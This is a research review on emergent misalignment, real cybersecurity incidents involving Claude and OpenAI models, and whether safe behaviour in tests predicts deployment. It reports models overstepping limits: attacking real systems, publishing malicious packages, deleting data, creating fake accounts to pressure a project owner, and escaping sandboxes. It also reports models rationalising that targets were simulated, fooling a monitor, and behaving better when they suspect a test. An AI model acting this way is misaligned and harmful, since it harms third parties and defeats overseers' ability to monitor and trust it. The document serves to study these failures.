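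Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, propose that the effect instead depends on distance from the training data. They used the original model's internal representation to measure how similar 822 prompts were to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the more similar prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The pattern didn't appear when they told a model to play an evil character. Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, roughly halved the misalignment from fine-tuning.

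The correlation may exaggerate how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the network layer with the strongest correlation. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would later answer badly. Both explanations may be partly right, since fine-tuning could strengthen a villainous persona mainly for prompts that resemble the training data.

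### Misconduct that ordinary tests miss

Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, but this repair may not be reliable. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to fix the problem almost at once, largely because their answers differed in length from the bad ones. When the lengths were matched, further bad examples could make the models misaligned again.

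Safety training may repair a model's behavior only on the questions researchers usually ask. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. The models could pass the standard questions but still give misaligned answers when the prompt asked for an answer formatted as code.

Mixing good and bad examples had a similar result. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the code format. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

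Test questions come from their own distribution, which can differ from that of real use. If prompts with the code format made up 5% of real use and none of the test, the model with 20% insecure code would give misaligned answers in at least 1.1% of real use but almost never in the test. Asking thousands more questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Models that attacked real systems

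In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a secret on a target machine. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | How it explained the target |
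|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Part of a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated system, then stopped | Part of a replica of the internet, until it concluded otherwise |
| Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a company's user data and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Took control of another party's machine after trying to abandon an impossible task | Part of the exercise |

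Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence from its run in isolation, they were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

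Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. In replays, it acted against the real company about 69% of the time. Adding proof that the business was real barely changed this rate. A notice that access was forbidden reduced it to 23%, and most of those remaining cases involved reading data. An explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

Training may have contributed to the claims that the environment was simulated, because many of Anthropic's training environments are. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 are simulated, and that a model sees evidence 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The model should still estimate a 91% chance that it is in a simulation, so it could be wrong without being biased. But a 9% chance of attacking strangers would be a good reason to stop, and this explanation doesn't account for Mythos 5 continuing as the evidence grew stronger. Anthropic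 didn't find a definite root cause.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the owner into accepting it.

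Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated this case in a simulation. They added up to 16 statements to the model's notes indicating that the owner was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 correctly answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm. Testing a model only by asking what it should do can therefore miss what it does during a long task.

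### Does conduct drift during a long task?

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 about the project's owner after every turn of the 25 runs. The model claimed more and more often that the owner was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. Its own earlier reasoning may have influenced its later answers, much as language models make more arithmetic errors after their own mistakes. Alternatively, the added statements may have had less influence as newer text accumulated.

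This is limited evidence of drift. It comes from one model in one scenario, with at most 50 turns per run, while the runs in Anthropic's incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. It also concerns the model's claims rather than its conduct, which had little room to get worse because the model attacked in every run. Ordinary long conversations may differ, since they usually lack a blocked task that pushes the model towards a particular conclusion.

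### When a model can tell a test from real use

Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it doesn't suspect it is being tested, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 95% of tests and 1% of real use, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 1%, while the rate in real use is 19.8%. If it could always tell tests from real use, testers could learn nothing about its behavior in real use without further assumptions. The same problem arises when training and deployment data don't overlap.

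Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for the newer Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models mentioned this far more often. The newer models may have behaved better because they suspected a test, so the researchers can't say how much of the improvement is real.

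Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave worse, because it may treat harmful actions as acceptable when it thinks nobody is affected. GPT-6 Astra attempted the attack in 32% of runs, but it stated in 89% of runs that the results were fabricated, so it might behave better when it believes its surroundings are real. However, such statements aren't strong evidence that a model would be harmless in reality, because Mythos 5 made similar ones while attacking real people. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI finding that models expressed awareness of a simulation in 0.76% of the company's real internal traffic.

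Results also depend on how the test is designed. In Anthropic's version of the security exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, such as faking an identity, and used an automated tester that tried to provoke misconduct. Both sets of results can be accurate, but neither estimates how often these models would do harm in ordinary use.

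Monitoring real use avoids the artificial setting, but a model's biased reasoning can mislead monitors too. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's claims that the environment was simulated, and about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning.

### Does safe conduct in training predict safe conduct elsewhere?

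One view is that safe conduct in training is weak evidence of safe conduct later, because more capable systems will meet less familiar situations. People will give them longer and more varied tasks, and the systems will find options that nobody anticipated. In the AISI exercises, attempted attacks rose across successive OpenAI models from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles rather than harm, so greater ability could remove its main reason for stopping. Anthropic's pre-release tests also gave no warning of the incidents. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

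The other view is that broad safety training can teach behavior that carries over to new situations. The best evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with a wider range of safety tasks. In some tasks of this kind, a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible, and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. Such tasks separate the goal "finish the task" from "finish the task within the rules", much as randomly placed coins separated two goals in CoinRun.

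Anthropic then scored the models for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The averages were about 5.2 for the half-trained version, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5, and 2.8 for the version with more safety tasks. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the released model's training, partly because its employees found the model more usable without them, and now calls the omission a mistake.

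Newer models also did better. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.7 and 1.6, even though Anthropic hadn't closely tracked biased reasoning during their training. In simulated coding tasks that a model couldn't complete without testing the limits of its environment, Mythos 5 tried to get out of that environment in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Mythos 5.1 is the most capable of the three, so misconduct doesn't always rise with capability.

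These gains may not extend to every situation. When Anthropic replayed single decisions from the real incidents, Opus 5 always held back at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but almost never at the point where the internal research model had begun its attack. The newer models are also more aware of tests, which makes their improvement in simulations hard to interpret.

Some developers hope that explaining the reasons behind rules will help a model apply them in new situations. Anthropic's experiment varied the range of tasks but not the explanations, so it doesn't test this. The closest evidence comes from training models on insecure code that users had requested for education. This harmless reason prevented misalignment on the standard questions, so the stated reason for an action can affect what a model learns from it. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, trained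 on the same data, still gave misaligned answers when a prompt mentioned an educational purpose.
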